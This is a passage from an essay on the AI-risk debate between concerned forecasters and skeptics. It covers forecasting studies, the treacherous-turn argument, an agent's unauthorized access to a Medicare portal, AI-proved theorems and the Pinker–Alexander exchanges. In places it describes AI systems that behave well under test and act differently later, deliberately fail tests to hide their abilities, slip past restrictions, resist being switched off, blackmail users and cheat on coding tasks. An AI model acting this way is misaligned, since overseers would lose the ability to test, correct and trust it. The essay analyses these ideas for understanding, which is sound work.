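| Between 2100 and 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| Between 2200 and 3023 | 1% | 20% |
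| Not within 1,000 years | 60% | 70% |

In the last row, the concerned group put the chance of grave harm over the next thousand years at 40 per cent, and the skeptics put it at 30. (The skeptics' figures add up to more than 100 because each is a separate median.) The concerned group placed nearly all of the risk in this century, while the skeptics spread it over the whole millennium. The concerned group's median estimate of the year in which AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045. The skeptics' median was 2450, and three of them answered "never".

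The skeptics expected centuries to pass between powerful AI and AI in charge, for several reasons. Some important tasks would still need people even after AI could do most mental work, as they thought had happened with self-driving cars. Robots would improve more slowly than software, and an AI without them would struggle to control the physical world. People might also decide not to use what they had built. The skeptics gave a 20 per cent chance that powerful AI would exist by 2100 without being in wide use, while the concerned group gave it 4 per cent.

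The concerned group also thought the best outcomes were more likely. It gave a 38 per cent chance to a world in 2100 with powerful AI in wide use and typical well-being above 8 out of 10, while the skeptics gave it 13.5 per cent. The skeptics doubted that AI would transform life this century, for better or worse. They thought a world of middling well-being was the most likely outcome, at 25.5 per cent.

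This agreement is weak because it depends on counting misery and mass death together with extinction, and the groups remained far apart on extinction itself. The two groups' median forecasts for AI deliberately killing everyone by 2100 were 12 per cent and about 0.02 per cent. Forecasts for the year 3023 are also the least reliable in the study, and participants on both sides called their long-range forecasts speculative.

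Even so, the result changes what the two sides could usefully argue about. A skeptic who expects serious harm in 2300 has reasons to support research on AI safety, though perhaps not an emergency halt. Several skeptics objected to being called unconcerned, and one said "for us a 1% risk is a high risk". Another saw no reason for governments to treat a 1 per cent chance that AI would kill most of humanity differently from a 25 per cent chance.

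### Whose reasoning they trusted

The last explanation is that the groups disagreed about how to reason. Rosenberg and colleagues noticed that both sides accepted the rule that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but applied it to different claims. The skeptics thought it extraordinary that AI would wipe out humans, who had survived for hundreds of thousands of years, while the concerned group thought it extraordinary that people would keep living safely beside something much smarter than themselves.

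A concerned participant, using the alias Teshi, described how the two sides can use the same method and reach very different estimates of the risk of extinction. A skeptic lists the things that must happen for humanity to die out, estimates the chance of each, and multiplies. A concerned person does the same with the things that must happen for humanity to survive. If each lists four conditions and gives each condition a 50 per cent chance, the skeptic gets a 6 per cent chance of extinction and the concerned person gets a 6 per cent chance of survival. Both multiplied correctly, but their answers depend almost entirely on which outcome they took as the default.

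The answers to questions about other people's opinions are the most direct evidence of distrust. For each group, the most informative question that would be settled by 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The skeptics would put the risk at 1 per cent if the median superforecaster came to believe that extinction from AI was at least 5 per cent likely, and at 0.02 per cent otherwise. Most of them would not change their estimate if leading safety researchers became less worried. One skeptic explained that the researchers had not been convincing so far, so there was no obvious reason to follow them when they changed their minds.

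This need not be tribalism. If people whose judgment you respect have changed their minds by 2030, they have probably seen something that would also convince you. Rosenberg and colleagues think this explanation is more likely. But if they are right, persuading the other side is difficult, because a convert's testimony will mainly influence the group the convert came from.

It is less clear whether the groups also reason differently about subjects other than AI, as the word "worldview" implies, because the study did not examine this. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that if the concerned group trusts long theoretical arguments only when the subject is AI, it may be making a special exception for a favourite idea. Another replied that the group may rely on long arguments only because it predicts a break with the past, which would be little evidence of how its members think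 in general. Giving both groups an unrelated question on which history and theory conflict would help settle this.

A third commenter thought the skeptics' resistance was evidence against the argument, because an argument that doesn't persuade smart people with a good record of prediction is probably not strong enough to overcome the usual presumption against complicated stories about the future. That is a reasonable point about how persuasive the argument is, but the superforecasters earned their record on short-term questions. In one comparison with other forecasters, the average question was open for 214 days.

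### Is this dispute unusually stubborn?

Two months of work with so little agreement should be compared with other collaborations between opponents before it is judged a failure or taken as proof that one side is closed-minded. Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025) provide a comparison in *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*. They contacted 87 people from 18 adversarial collaborations, mostly in psychology and economics, and received replies from 29, who represented 13 projects.

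Of the 29 respondents, 10 said that beliefs had changed, seven said they had not, and 12 gave answers that Isch and colleagues classed as complicated. Many of these 12 said that each theory held under different conditions. Nobody said that the results had favoured the opponent's theory over their own, and five complained that their opponents had not changed their views enough. Yet 27 of the 29 said they would take part in another such project, nine of them only under the right circumstances.

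The AI study can be counted in a similar way. Not counting the typing error, six concerned participants lowered their forecasts and five skeptics raised theirs, so 11 of the 22 moved at least slightly towards the other side. Without the three who attributed their change to the reaction of politicians and the public, and the one who gave no reason, the number is seven, or 32 per cent. This is close to 34 per cent partly by luck, since some of the seven moved by a tiny amount and the scholars answered a vaguer question about whether either side had shifted.

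The survey probably overstates how successful other collaborations are. Nobody who had abandoned a project replied, and people may remember themselves as more open-minded than they were. Tetlock, who has long promoted the method, also co-wrote both studies. All of this suggests that the true rate of changed minds elsewhere is lower than 34 per cent, so the AI participants look more typical and, by this rough standard, not unusually stubborn.

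The AI participants also had less evidence than the scholars in the survey, who had usually designed an experiment together and seen its results. Even then, Isch and colleagues found that the scholars rarely gave up a theory. The AI participants had only arguments, background reading and two months of news, and most of the questions they agreed on will not have answers until 2030.

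## What predictions and events have settled, and what they have not

Most of the questions in the 2023 study won't be resolved until 2030, but other predictions about AI can already be checked. Each side accuses the other of holding views that such results can't disprove. Critics say that no observation could refute the advocates' warnings, and advocates say that critics replace every test as soon as a machine passes it.

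### If a dangerous AI would behave well

Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* that an AI could pass a safety test somewhere it can do no harm and still be dangerous. In what he called the treacherous turn, a hostile AI clever enough to understand its situation would behave well during the test so that people would release it, and would reveal its real goals only once nobody could stop it.

The legal scholar Danaher (2015), in *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters*, compared Bostrom's objection with an argument in the philosophy of religion. Philosophers who argue from suffering against the existence of God point to cases such as a deer dying unseen in a forest fire. They argue that the suffering seems to serve no greater good, so it probably serves none, and a good and all-powerful God would have prevented it. Skeptical theists reply that God may have reasons beyond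 human understanding, so the fact that suffering seems pointless doesn't show that it is. Bostrom similarly argues that the fact that an AI seems safe doesn't show that it is, because it too may be following a longer-term plan than people can understand.

Danaher granted many of the advocates' claims and made the comparison to "debug" their argument, not to ridicule it. He saw that skeptical theism has troubling consequences that the treacherous turn might share. Someone who really believes that seemingly pointless suffering may serve a hidden good has no clear reason to help a child they find tied to a tree and bleeding. The treacherous turn affects only how people deal with AI, but the consequences there could still be serious. Bostrom thought an AI might also hide its abilities by deliberately failing the harder tests. If so, some existing machine might already be dangerous and waiting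 to act. Danaher's examples were Google's self-driving car and Watson, IBM's quiz-show computer.

He drew two opposite conclusions and declined to choose between them. One is that if an idea makes people suspicious of Watson, the idea is absurd and needs revising. Such an idea resembles the philosopher David Hume's doubt that past sunrises give any reason to expect another, which everybody sensibly ignores in daily life. The other is that Bostrom is right about how a superintelligence might reason, in which case Bostrom is not worried enough, and people should shut down all AI research and hope that no machine is already superintelligent.

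Many positions are possible between those conclusions, because the value of a test depends on how often a dangerous AI would pass it. Suppose someone thinks a system has a 20 per cent chance of being dangerous, and assumes that a safe system always passes.

| Chance that a dangerous system passes | Chance that the system is dangerous, once it has passed |
|---|---|
| 100% | 20% |
| 90% | 18% |
| 50% | 11% |
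| 10% | 2.4% |

Only people who hold the view in the first row can treat an AI's good behaviour in a test as no evidence of safety, and they also expect never to catch a dangerous AI misbehaving in one. An advocate who would worry more if an AI misbehaved must worry at least slightly less when it behaves well.

In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) accuse Yudkowsky and Soares of making claims that no evidence could disprove. The three founded the AI company Mechanize, and they write that its critics say its work will destroy the world. An online appendix to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, cites cases of AI models blackmailing people, cheating on coding tasks and driving users to delusion as signs of "alien drives". But Yudkowsky and Soares consider friendly behaviour weak evidence against such drives, because companies train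 chatbots to sound friendly. Barnett and colleagues reply that a coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office could also be plotting to poison everyone, but nobody believes this without specific evidence.

Unlike an AI, the colleague in the cookie comparison was not repeatedly trained to be friendly. This training makes an AI's friendliness weaker evidence of its intentions, but it is still evidence, and there is now a great deal of it. In 2015, Danaher could reasonably say that people would observe an AI mainly in an artificial test environment, which gives weaker grounds for judging its intentions than the whole of creation gives for judging God's. By 2025, as Barnett and colleagues point out, millions of people were using AI every day in situations that had never appeared in its training. They also argue that the bad behaviour on the list is human rather than alien, since Hitler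 was a real person, but such behaviour is hardly reassuring in something more powerful than people.

Some critics have called the treacherous turn unrealistic. Muehlhauser (2021), in *Treacherous turns in the wild*, replied with a case from about twenty years earlier. Charles Ofria, a computer scientist, wanted to stop simulated organisms from evolving to copy themselves faster. He programmed the system to pause after each mutation, measure the mutant's copying rate in a separate test environment, and delete any mutant that was faster than its parent. The organisms evolved to recognize the test environment, where the inputs never changed, and "played dead" in it. When Ofria varied the inputs, they evolved to do the tasks that sped up copying only some of the time. An organism that did a task half the time had a 50 per cent chance of avoiding deletion. Ofria finally succeeded by tracking each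 family line and deleting, as the simulation ran, any organism that would have copied itself faster than its ancestors.

So a system can learn to behave differently under test without being intelligent. But Ofria noticed the behaviour and stopped it. An organism with a 50 per cent chance of passing one varied test has only about a 0.1 per cent chance of passing ten. His experience supports Bostrom's claim that testing alone can fail, but it weakens any suggestion that people could never detect such behaviour.

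Advocates also reply that a superintelligence would be harder to beat than Ofria's organisms. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) makes this reply to Richards and colleagues, who argued in Noema that people could intervene at successive stages. The paper argues that a superintelligence, once it exists, would probably find resources without human help, manipulate existing economic systems and hack its way past restrictions, and that expecting people to notice the threat and turn it off underestimates the problem. This may be right, but the same reply could be made to any safeguard, because a system assumed to be able to outwit people could also outwit the people running the safeguard. The reply has much less force against precautions that people take earlier, with weaker systems.

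Much therefore depends on whether AI will spend a long period capable enough to reveal its faults but still weak enough for people to correct them. Barnett and colleagues expect such a period, and compare future AIs to Microsoft, which nobody could easily shut off but which can't take over the world. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that methods which work on a weak AI must also work, on the first try, on one that could kill everyone. Bostrom allowed for only a brief moment between an AI's first thought of deceiving people and its learning to hide that thought. The models caught scheming by 2025 are some evidence for both sides, since they show that training can produce scheming and that people can so far catch at least some of it.

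A theory can also be testable against one rival but not another. Some critics expected AIs to remain tools with no goals of their own, and every AI that resists being switched off is evidence against that view. Barnett and colleagues, however, agree with Yudkowsky that some AIs will be powerful enough to resist control in some circumstances. The two camps expect much the same events until quite late, so their disagreement about the outcome is equally hard for either side to test. Still, someone who is nearly certain of catastrophe because they understand how intelligence works should be able to predict something surprising before then, and critics can fairly ask for such a prediction.

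### When critics change the test

Advocates complain in turn that the critics' position is hard to test. Critics used to say that machines would never play grandmaster chess, translate well or prove deep theorems. Each time a machine does one of these things, advocates say, critics decide that it never required real intelligence and name something else.

Critics sometimes have good reason to change their test for intelligence. People chose chess because they assumed that anything able to play it well could do much else. Then a program that could only play chess beat Kasparov, so the assumption was wrong and it made sense to drop the test. Critics also disagree with each other. If one says the mark of intelligence is chess and another says it is translation, the group seems to change its mind even though neither person has.

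The charge is fair when the same person keeps changing tests without becoming less confident. Hofstadter gave up his forecast of a long timeline along with his tests. A critic who won't say in advance what result would change their mind holds a view as untestable as the one in the first row of the table above.

### Forecasts that have come due

The oldest forecasts were wrong, which counts against the advocates. Simon predicted that machines would do all human work by 1985. KQED's *Singularities Surround Us* quotes the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, who said in 1970 that a machine with the general intelligence of an average human was "from three to eight years" away, or 1978 at the latest. In a 1954 demonstration, a computer with a vocabulary of 250 words translated 49 sentences about chemistry, and researchers then said they would solve translation in general within three to five years. They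 missed that deadline, and funders withdrew their support.

KQED used translation to argue that AI advances in occasional bursts separated by long periods of slow progress, not exponentially as Kurzweil believed. That was a fair description of the history up to then. Translation is now the task on which Americans are most likely to tell pollsters that AI beats professionals, so the example has held up about as poorly as some of the predictions it was meant to challenge.

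*On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes a more personal case. Its author had the impression that some dramatic and apparently overconfident belief about technology had guided Yudkowsky's work at each stage of his career. The author admits to picking the examples that came to mind first, and to being unsure that these beliefs really guided the work. Picking examples this way can make almost anyone with a long public career look either foolish or far-sighted.

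A tournament avoids that problem because the organizers fix the questions before anyone knows the answers. By mid-2025, 38 of the 2022 tournament's 172 questions had been resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares the answers with the forecasts. Both groups underestimated AI progress. The table gives the probability each group assigned to the results on three standard language-model tests and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025.

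| What AI achieved | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (academic and professional knowledge) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The experts gave the Olympiad result about 3.7 times the probability that the superforecasters did, so under Bayes' rule, the odds that the experts better understood AI progress should rise by a factor of 3.7. Multiplying the ratios for all four results gives about 65, which is too high because the results are not independent. Rapid improvement in language models contributed to all four, and anyone who underestimated it would have missed them all. The right figure is between 3.7 and 65.

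Across all 38 questions, however, the superforecasters and the experts were almost equally accurate. Both groups were too optimistic about green technology, the experts more so. The experts' median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 a kilogram and the superforecasters' was $4.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. The experts expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year and the superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the machines removed only 0.01 million. The experts may have done better on AI partly because they tended to expect fast progress in general, which happened to be right for AI but not for hydrogen.

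Individual forecasters in both groups also failed to beat two crude rules, one that assumed nothing would change and another that extended the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many of the questions were about unlikely events, which didn't happen, or about things that change slowly. The critics' principle that dramatic things rarely happen would therefore have scored well on the tournament as a whole, but assuming no change would have been wrong on all four AI questions.

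The most useful result for this dispute is that participants' accuracy on the short-term questions had almost no correlation with their estimates of long-term risk. Asking the best forecasters therefore can't settle the argument about extinction, at least when accuracy is judged on 38 questions. The comparison uses risk estimates from 2022, so it doesn't show whether the Olympiad result led any participants to change theirs. On the institute's newer panel, experts' ratings of AI's likely impact by 2040 rose only slightly over about nine months, and those ratings don't measure how dangerous AI will be.

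### Kokotajlo's two scenarios

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, probably has the best individual forecasting record among advocates. In 2021, before ChatGPT existed, he wrote a year-by-year account of how AI would develop up to 2026. Williams, who is skeptical of superintelligence, thinks the account has held up surprisingly well and that advocates have predicted AI's capabilities better than many of their critics. Some of this impression comes from selection, since readers remember the scenario that came true and forget the ones that didn't. But Kokotajlo published detailed predictions in advance, which few critics have done.

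He then led the writing of *AI 2027* (2025), a scenario that continues through the development of superintelligence. It opens in mid-2025 with "stumbling agents". Companies advertise them as personal assistants that can order a burrito, but few people use them. Meanwhile, specialized coding and research agents begin to transform their professions out of public view. This part of the forecast was only months ahead, so getting it right earns limited credit. The scenario's important claims concern 2027 and after. It has two endings, one leading to a possible AI takeover and the other to a slowdown with more control.

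The year in the title is easy to misread. A scenario describes one course of events, usually the likeliest. The likeliest (or modal) year for an event can come well before the median, the year by which it has an even chance of having happened. Suppose someone gives an event a 10 per cent chance of happening in 2026, 20 per cent in 2027, 15 per cent in 2028 and 10 per cent in 2029, and spreads the rest thinly over later decades. The likeliest single year is 2027, but the cumulative probability doesn't pass 50 per cent until 2029.

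According to *AI 2027 vs. Reality*, Kokotajlo gave about a 50 per cent chance that 2027 would end without even the scenario's "superhuman coder", an AI better than the best human programmers, and by mid-2025 his median had moved to around 2030. If 2027 ends without such a coder, critics will be able to say that the story was wrong, but this would be only mild evidence against an author who gave that outcome even odds. Some critics will see the later median as an excuse prepared in advance, though never revising a forecast would be worse.

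### The theorems of 2026

De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, list several major mathematical results that AI produced in 2026. In May, AI disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by Paul Erdős. In September, OpenAI released a proof that settled the Navier–Stokes problem about the motion of fluids, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, and in October it released solutions to hundreds of other open questions. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture that bears on how prime numbers are distributed.

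The proof is a program in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Within a day, the organizations behind Lean and its main mathematics library said they had "full confidence" that the proof was correct, as Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*.

Hardly anyone had expected a proof of the Riemann hypothesis so soon. A year earlier, about a quarter of an expert panel had given AI a 30 per cent chance or less of solving any Millennium problem by 2040. Yudkowsky, quoted in Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), wrote that one week before the proof, forecasters still expected the problem to remain unsolved until 2035. He also called it the "obvious coal mine canary" for dangerously advanced AI, the one mathematical result that people had named in advance. He reasoned that the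 same methods should make AI very good at anything people can definitely test, including making better AI. He compared the news to a private company announcing a million tons of partly enriched uranium, which isn't yet fit for weapons but comes from a process that may soon produce weapons-grade uranium.

The argument about methods deserves attention, but the claim about the canary is doubtful. Whatever Yudkowsky and his friends had in mind, the concerned participants in the 2023 study had said in advance that their estimates of the risk of catastrophe would not change much if an AI solved a famous open problem.

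### How critics responded

Aaronson (2026) titled his response *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, a joke at the expense of people who still call language models stochastic parrots. Some readers took the title literally and scolded him for belittling AI. At a dinner the night before the announcement, someone had asked him whether an AI proof was still several years off, and he had answered that nobody should be sure of such things any more. In 2008 he had guessed that human-level AI would take centuries or millennia. Proving a theorem is not the same as reaching human-level AI, but he had clearly lost confidence in long timelines before the proof was announced.

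Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and one of the best-known critics of language models, calls the achievement "truly, genuinely amazing" in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude* (2026). But he argues that an exceptionally talented mathematician guided the work for months, that current AI could not have done it alone, and that AGI has not arrived, because AGI wouldn't have needed the mathematician. The last point is sound. How much Alpöge contributed is less clear, because Singal (2026) writes in *The Strange, Dark Tale* that Alpöge himself gave more of the credit to Claude.

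Marcus also asks in his subtitle why the proof wasn't "immediately rescuing the market". But he says the news came on a Friday just after the market closed, and he published that Sunday, before share prices could react. His underlying question is still a good one, because a theorem about prime numbers doesn't show that AI will soon transform the economy, and it isn't yet evidence against critics who expect slow economic change. Whether machines can do original intellectual work is a separate question, and many critics used to say they couldn't.

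De Toffoli and Duede come closest to changing the test. They define a proof as something that people can share and follow and that gives them insight, and conclude that AI has not produced one for the Riemann hypothesis. The introduction to their article calls the definition "radical" and "new". Their complaint has a basis, because the proof runs to 17.4 million lines of code and Alpöge released no version in ordinary mathematical language. He first put its length at more than 250,000 pages, then said that this was a joke and that he had deliberately made it long. Landymore puts the true figure at about 60,000 pages.

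Mathematicians made similar complaints about the 1976 computer-assisted proof of the four-colour theorem, so the wish for proofs that people can understand did not begin as an objection to AI. That wish is a good reason to want a better proof, but it doesn't bear on whether the hypothesis is true or on what AI can do. It would also be odd to worry less about a powerful machine because nobody can follow its reasoning.

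Others did not accept the result. Singal describes how a woman claimed to have debunked the proof and how many people spread her claim. They were not necessarily critics of superintelligence, and some may have just enjoyed the story. Her claim attracted believers even though this was one of the few disputes about AI that a person with a computer could check without trusting either side, since Alpöge had published the code with his announcement.

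### One breach, two readings

Events outside mathematics are harder to score. On 18 June 2026, an AI agent built by OpenAI gained unauthorized access to a data portal run by Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI told the government twelve weeks later, in an email to Medicare's public inbox. The government said there was no evidence that anyone's personal health records had been accessed. The incident became public in September, soon after a researcher resigned from Anthropic with a widely shared warning that AI could cause human extinction within a few years.

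Korman (2026), in *AI Doom Is Not Cybersecurity*, reads the breach as an ordinary security failure. He takes it to show that AI companies need better controls on what their systems can reach, and he argues that people who warn about extinction make this harder. He says they think a superintelligence could get past any control, so they put all their hopes in alignment and security comes to seem pointless. He concludes that the doomers "are the risk". He quotes Soares, who fears a machine that could start with hardly any resources and acquire nuclear weapons, and an OpenAI researcher who thinks that in the long run the only recourse is to make AIs not want to do bad things.

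Someone who shares Soares's fear can read the same facts as an early and fairly harmless example of the danger. A company that says it is building superintelligence did not keep one of its current agents out of a government system, and took twelve weeks to tell the government. On this reading, if the company can't contain this agent, it is unlikely to contain a much smarter one.

Korman makes a good point about definitions. If a superintelligence can by definition defeat every control, then nobody can control it, but that doesn't show whether anyone can build one. His charge that worried people are against security is weaker. A person can think that controls will fail eventually and still want them now, because they give people more time and because most AIs are not superintelligent.

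The breach doesn't favor either reading, because both predict breaches. Investigators could reduce the disagreement by finding out whether routine measures, such as tighter permissions, would have stopped the agent, and whether it misunderstood its instructions or knowingly went against them. A longer record would help more. It would support Korman's view if breaches became rarer as companies improved their security, and the worried view if breaches became more serious as agents improved, despite good security. Both readings support the same immediate measures, including faster reporting.

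### What a good record on capabilities implies

Advocates have been right more often than their critics that AI would soon do things most people thought were far off. This weakens one common reason for ignoring them, which is that they resemble a doomsday cult. Cegłowski advised people who can't judge the arguments to look at what kind of group is making them. A group's record of checkable predictions is part of that, and advocates have predicted benchmark scores more accurately than superforecasters.

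The record also includes evidence about the speed of progress, the part of the argument closest to the mathematical results. Williams cites an assessment by METR that Anthropic's models had improved on benchmarks at nearly twice their previous rate since October 2025, and that AI itself had probably caused most of the acceleration. AI speeding up AI development is the first step of the feedback loop that Good described in 1965, but the assessment doesn't show that the loop will run away.

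None of this confirms a forecast of catastrophe. The argument from capable AI to human extinction needs further premises about what AIs will want, whether people will be able to stop them, and whether they could kill everyone, and neither the Olympiad nor the Riemann hypothesis tests those premises.

How much a surprise about capabilities should change someone's estimate of the danger depends on how dangerous they already thought capable AI would be. Suppose that AI progress will be either slow or rapid, and that the results of 2025 and 2026 persuade two people to raise the chance of rapid progress from 20 to 60 per cent. The first accepts the medians from the 2026 expert panel, which put the risk of catastrophe this century at 2 per cent if progress is slow and 10 per cent if it is rapid. This person's overall estimate should rise from 3.6 to 6.8 per cent. The second doubts that even a very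 capable AI could or would kill billions of people, and puts the risk at 0.1 per cent if progress is slow and 0.2 per cent if it is rapid. This person's estimate should rise only from 0.12 to 0.16 per cent. Their estimates are now further apart, even though both people accepted the results and moved towards the advocates' view of the pace.

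## What happens in public debates

Steven Pinker and Scott Alexander began arguing in public about AI in 2022, and by November 2026 neither had persuaded the other. Pinker is a Harvard psychologist known for his books on language, the mind and human progress. Alexander is a psychiatrist who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten and helped write *AI 2027*. They still disagree even though both approve of settling disputes with bets and Pinker says they agree on almost everything else.

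One exchange can show how a dialogue stalls, but not how often that happens. This one attracted attention partly because it was so combative, and people who settle a disagreement by email seldom publish the emails. Hanania did publish his correspondence with Pinker, in *Pinker on Alignment and Intelligence*, and wrote that such conversations had shifted his views "quite a bit". But he already knew Pinker and had just written about diminishing returns to intelligence, so his views may already have been close to Pinker's.

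Pinker first set out his doubts at length in *Enlightenment Now* (2018), including a worry that AI safety would use up resources needed elsewhere. Freitas-Groff (2018), in *Why Can't Steven Pinker and AI Safety Altruists Get Along?*, replied that this begs the question, because whether the money is well spent depends on how serious the risk is. He added that a careful case for AI safety can accept that the risk is small and that AI could do great good.

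### Would larger models get smarter?

In June 2022, OpenAI's language model GPT-3 could write fluent text but made absurd mistakes. Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis collected the mistakes, and Scott Alexander argued that larger models would stop making them. In his reply, *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?*, Marcus put the chance that AI would need a paradigm shift at 90 per cent, against Alexander's 60. He also gave an 80 per cent chance that the solution would include symbol manipulation, meaning explicit rules applied to symbols as in algebra, against Alexander's 34.

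The two men's odds differed by factors of six and about eight. For comparison, the final odds of existential catastrophe given by the median skeptic and the median concerned participant in the 2023 forecasting study differed by a factor of more than 200. Scott Aaronson noticed that the two men's probabilities were much closer than their rhetoric. The two had also made bets about what AI would be able to do by 2030.

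*Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!* (Aaronson, 2022) contains an essay by Pinker, a response, and Pinker's answer to it. In the essay, Pinker separates the question of whether people think the way GPT-3 does from the question of whether making such models larger is the way to build better AI. He thought people don't think that way, partly because GPT-3 needed half a trillion words of training text, equal to about 10,000 years of continuous speech, whereas children learn to talk quite well in three years. But he pointed out that this doesn't settle the second question, because an aeroplane can outdo a bird without working like one.

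On the second question, he objected to the idea of general intelligence. He defined intelligence as the ability to use information to attain a goal in an environment. Whether a basketball strategy is clever, for example, depends on whether the team is trying to win or lose, and may depend on whether it plays under professional or college rules. He concluded that there are as many intelligences as there are goals and environments, and that engineers would build "just better and better gadgets", not a superintelligence.

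One critic considered whether each larger model would avoid the blunders of the one before and wrote, "Perhaps, though I doubt it." He thought that even success would not show that the models were approaching general intelligence, but he admitted that they had already refuted his intuitions about what such a program could do.

Aaronson conceded that he had no principled definition of superintelligence. He instead gave the example of an AI that responds to any situation as Albert Einstein would, but thinks a thousand times faster. Given the physics of 1904, it would find special relativity in a few hours and general relativity a few days later. He then added sped-up versions of other geniuses, each able to work with thousands of copies of itself, and asked whether these machines would soon be the main intellectual force on Earth. If so, he argued, superintelligence is possible in principle,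 and building it is an engineering problem.

Pinker gave three replies. First, Einstein was not a genius in many areas, such as world politics, where he proposed a world government. Second, a thousandfold increase in speed makes little difference to a search through all possible theories, because their number grows exponentially with their complexity. Third, science needs experiments, and faster thinking would not shorten them.

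The second reply doesn't address Aaronson's example. He pointed out in the comments that he had first assumed a machine as good as Einstein at finding shortcuts to the right theory, and only then made it faster. The third reply is much better. Suppose a research project is half thinking and half experiments. Thinking a thousand times faster makes the project only about twice as fast. If thinking takes 90 per cent of the time, the project becomes about ten times as fast, and if it takes 99 per cent, about 91 times. The size of the effect therefore depends on the field. AI has since had its most spectacular results in mathematics, which needs almost no experiments.

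Pinker didn't say whether Aaronson's machines would dominate intellectual life. He also dismissed the idea that an intelligent tool would develop "an alpha-male lust for domination", but didn't mention instrumental convergence, the argument advocates rely on, which doesn't depend on machines having anything like human ambition.

Aaronson thought reasonable people with similar views could end up on opposite sides because a single example could move one of them from dismissing an alarming extrapolation to accepting it. He compared this to early 2020, when some people saw Covid cases growing and felt a duty to explain why the extrapolation must be wrong. A month later, many of them accepted it and wished they had prepared. Pinker found the comparison unhelpful because infections can be counted, whereas he thought intelligence was not a quantity that could grow exponentially in the same sense.

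In the same discussion, Aaronson admitted that he had "utterly failed to predict the deep learning revolution", in a comment reprinted in New Savanna's *No one had predicted GPT-3. How do you update your priors?* (2022). He had once dismissed the idea that human-level AI would simply emerge once computers were fast enough as one of the stupidest he'd ever heard. Aaronson and Pinker continued their discussion that July in *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!* (2022).

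### A challenge and a refusal

The tone had changed by September 2026. *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (Franzen, 2026) reports that the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September, saying that neither it nor OpenAI, his previous employer, was acting responsibly. It also reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, then put the chance of AI causing human extinction within a decade at more than 10 per cent. Pinker's social media posts from this period annoyed Alexander, who wrote on 20 September that Pinker had "done enough calling us paranoid and preposterous" and should defend his position against someone who would push back. Alexander offered to debate "anywhere, anytime".

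Pinker declined the challenge six days later in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026), comparing it to a duel and saying that he would fire his pistol into the ground. He calls formal debates with an audience vote "a spectator sport, not an epistemic tool" because they reduce a complicated issue to two options, reward clever put-downs, turn the discussion into a contest for dominance, and depend on who happens to be in the audience. Alexander had called him a veteran of dozens of debates, but Pinker says that he has done only one of this kind. His side won that debate, in which one of his opponents, Malcolm Gladwell, opened by calling Pinker's hair effeminate.

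He also asked why anyone would bet on an audience's reaction when they could bet on a checkable prediction. Alexander and Marcus had already done what he recommended, in 2022.

In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander (2026) agrees that live debates are bad for finding the truth and writes that he "didn't propose a debate in order to seek truth". He jokes that he proposed one because California law forbids him to challenge Pinker to a duel. But he does think Pinker's public writing on AI has been dishonorable, and he wanted to read it back to him on a stage and "watch [him] squirm".

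Pinker had refused because he thought a debate would not help two people find out who is right, but according to this admission, Alexander wanted to hold him publicly responsible for what he had written. A cross-examination can do that even if it settles nothing about AI. An open letter can too, and its readers can look up the original words. On a stage, Pinker would have had a few seconds to remember exactly what he wrote four years earlier.

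### Is intelligence one quantity?

Pinker's letter gives four arguments against the doom scenarios. The first continues the 2022 discussion. He says that believers treat intelligence as "a quantity of power" and extrapolate it from animals through dull and clever people to AI, and finally to a superintelligence with "perfect omniscience". He replies that any intelligent system is a mechanism that is good at some problems and bad at others, and can learn about the world only by observation and experiment.

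Alexander answers that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in any ordinary sense of the word, that GPT-9 will be more intelligent than GPT-6, and that at some point AI will become more intelligent than people. He expects progress to level off eventually, but sees no good argument that this will happen just before AI reaches human level.

Alexander then defends the idea that mental abilities are correlated. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists call the common factor *g*. He cites studies that found something similar in rats, primates and birds. He says the same is true of AI models, and that those that translate best also write the best sonnets and make the best political forecasts, often without special training in those skills.

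Pinker has never denied that *g* exists. In 2022 he compared it to horsepower, a real property of a car that doesn't explain how the car moves. The comparison helps both sides. People who know nothing about engines can rank cars by horsepower and predict that next year's will have more, and Alexander needs little more than that to conclude that AI will keep improving. But more horsepower won't make a car fly, so Pinker can still say that a high score doesn't show which problems a machine can solve.

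The pattern across generations of AI is also weaker evidence than it looks. Cars became faster, safer and quieter between 1950 and 2020 because engineers worked on each of these qualities, not because a single quantity caused all three. The important part of Alexander's case is therefore his remark that AI models often gain skills nobody trained them for. A stricter test would compare models of the same age and size to see whether those that are better at one skill are also better at others.

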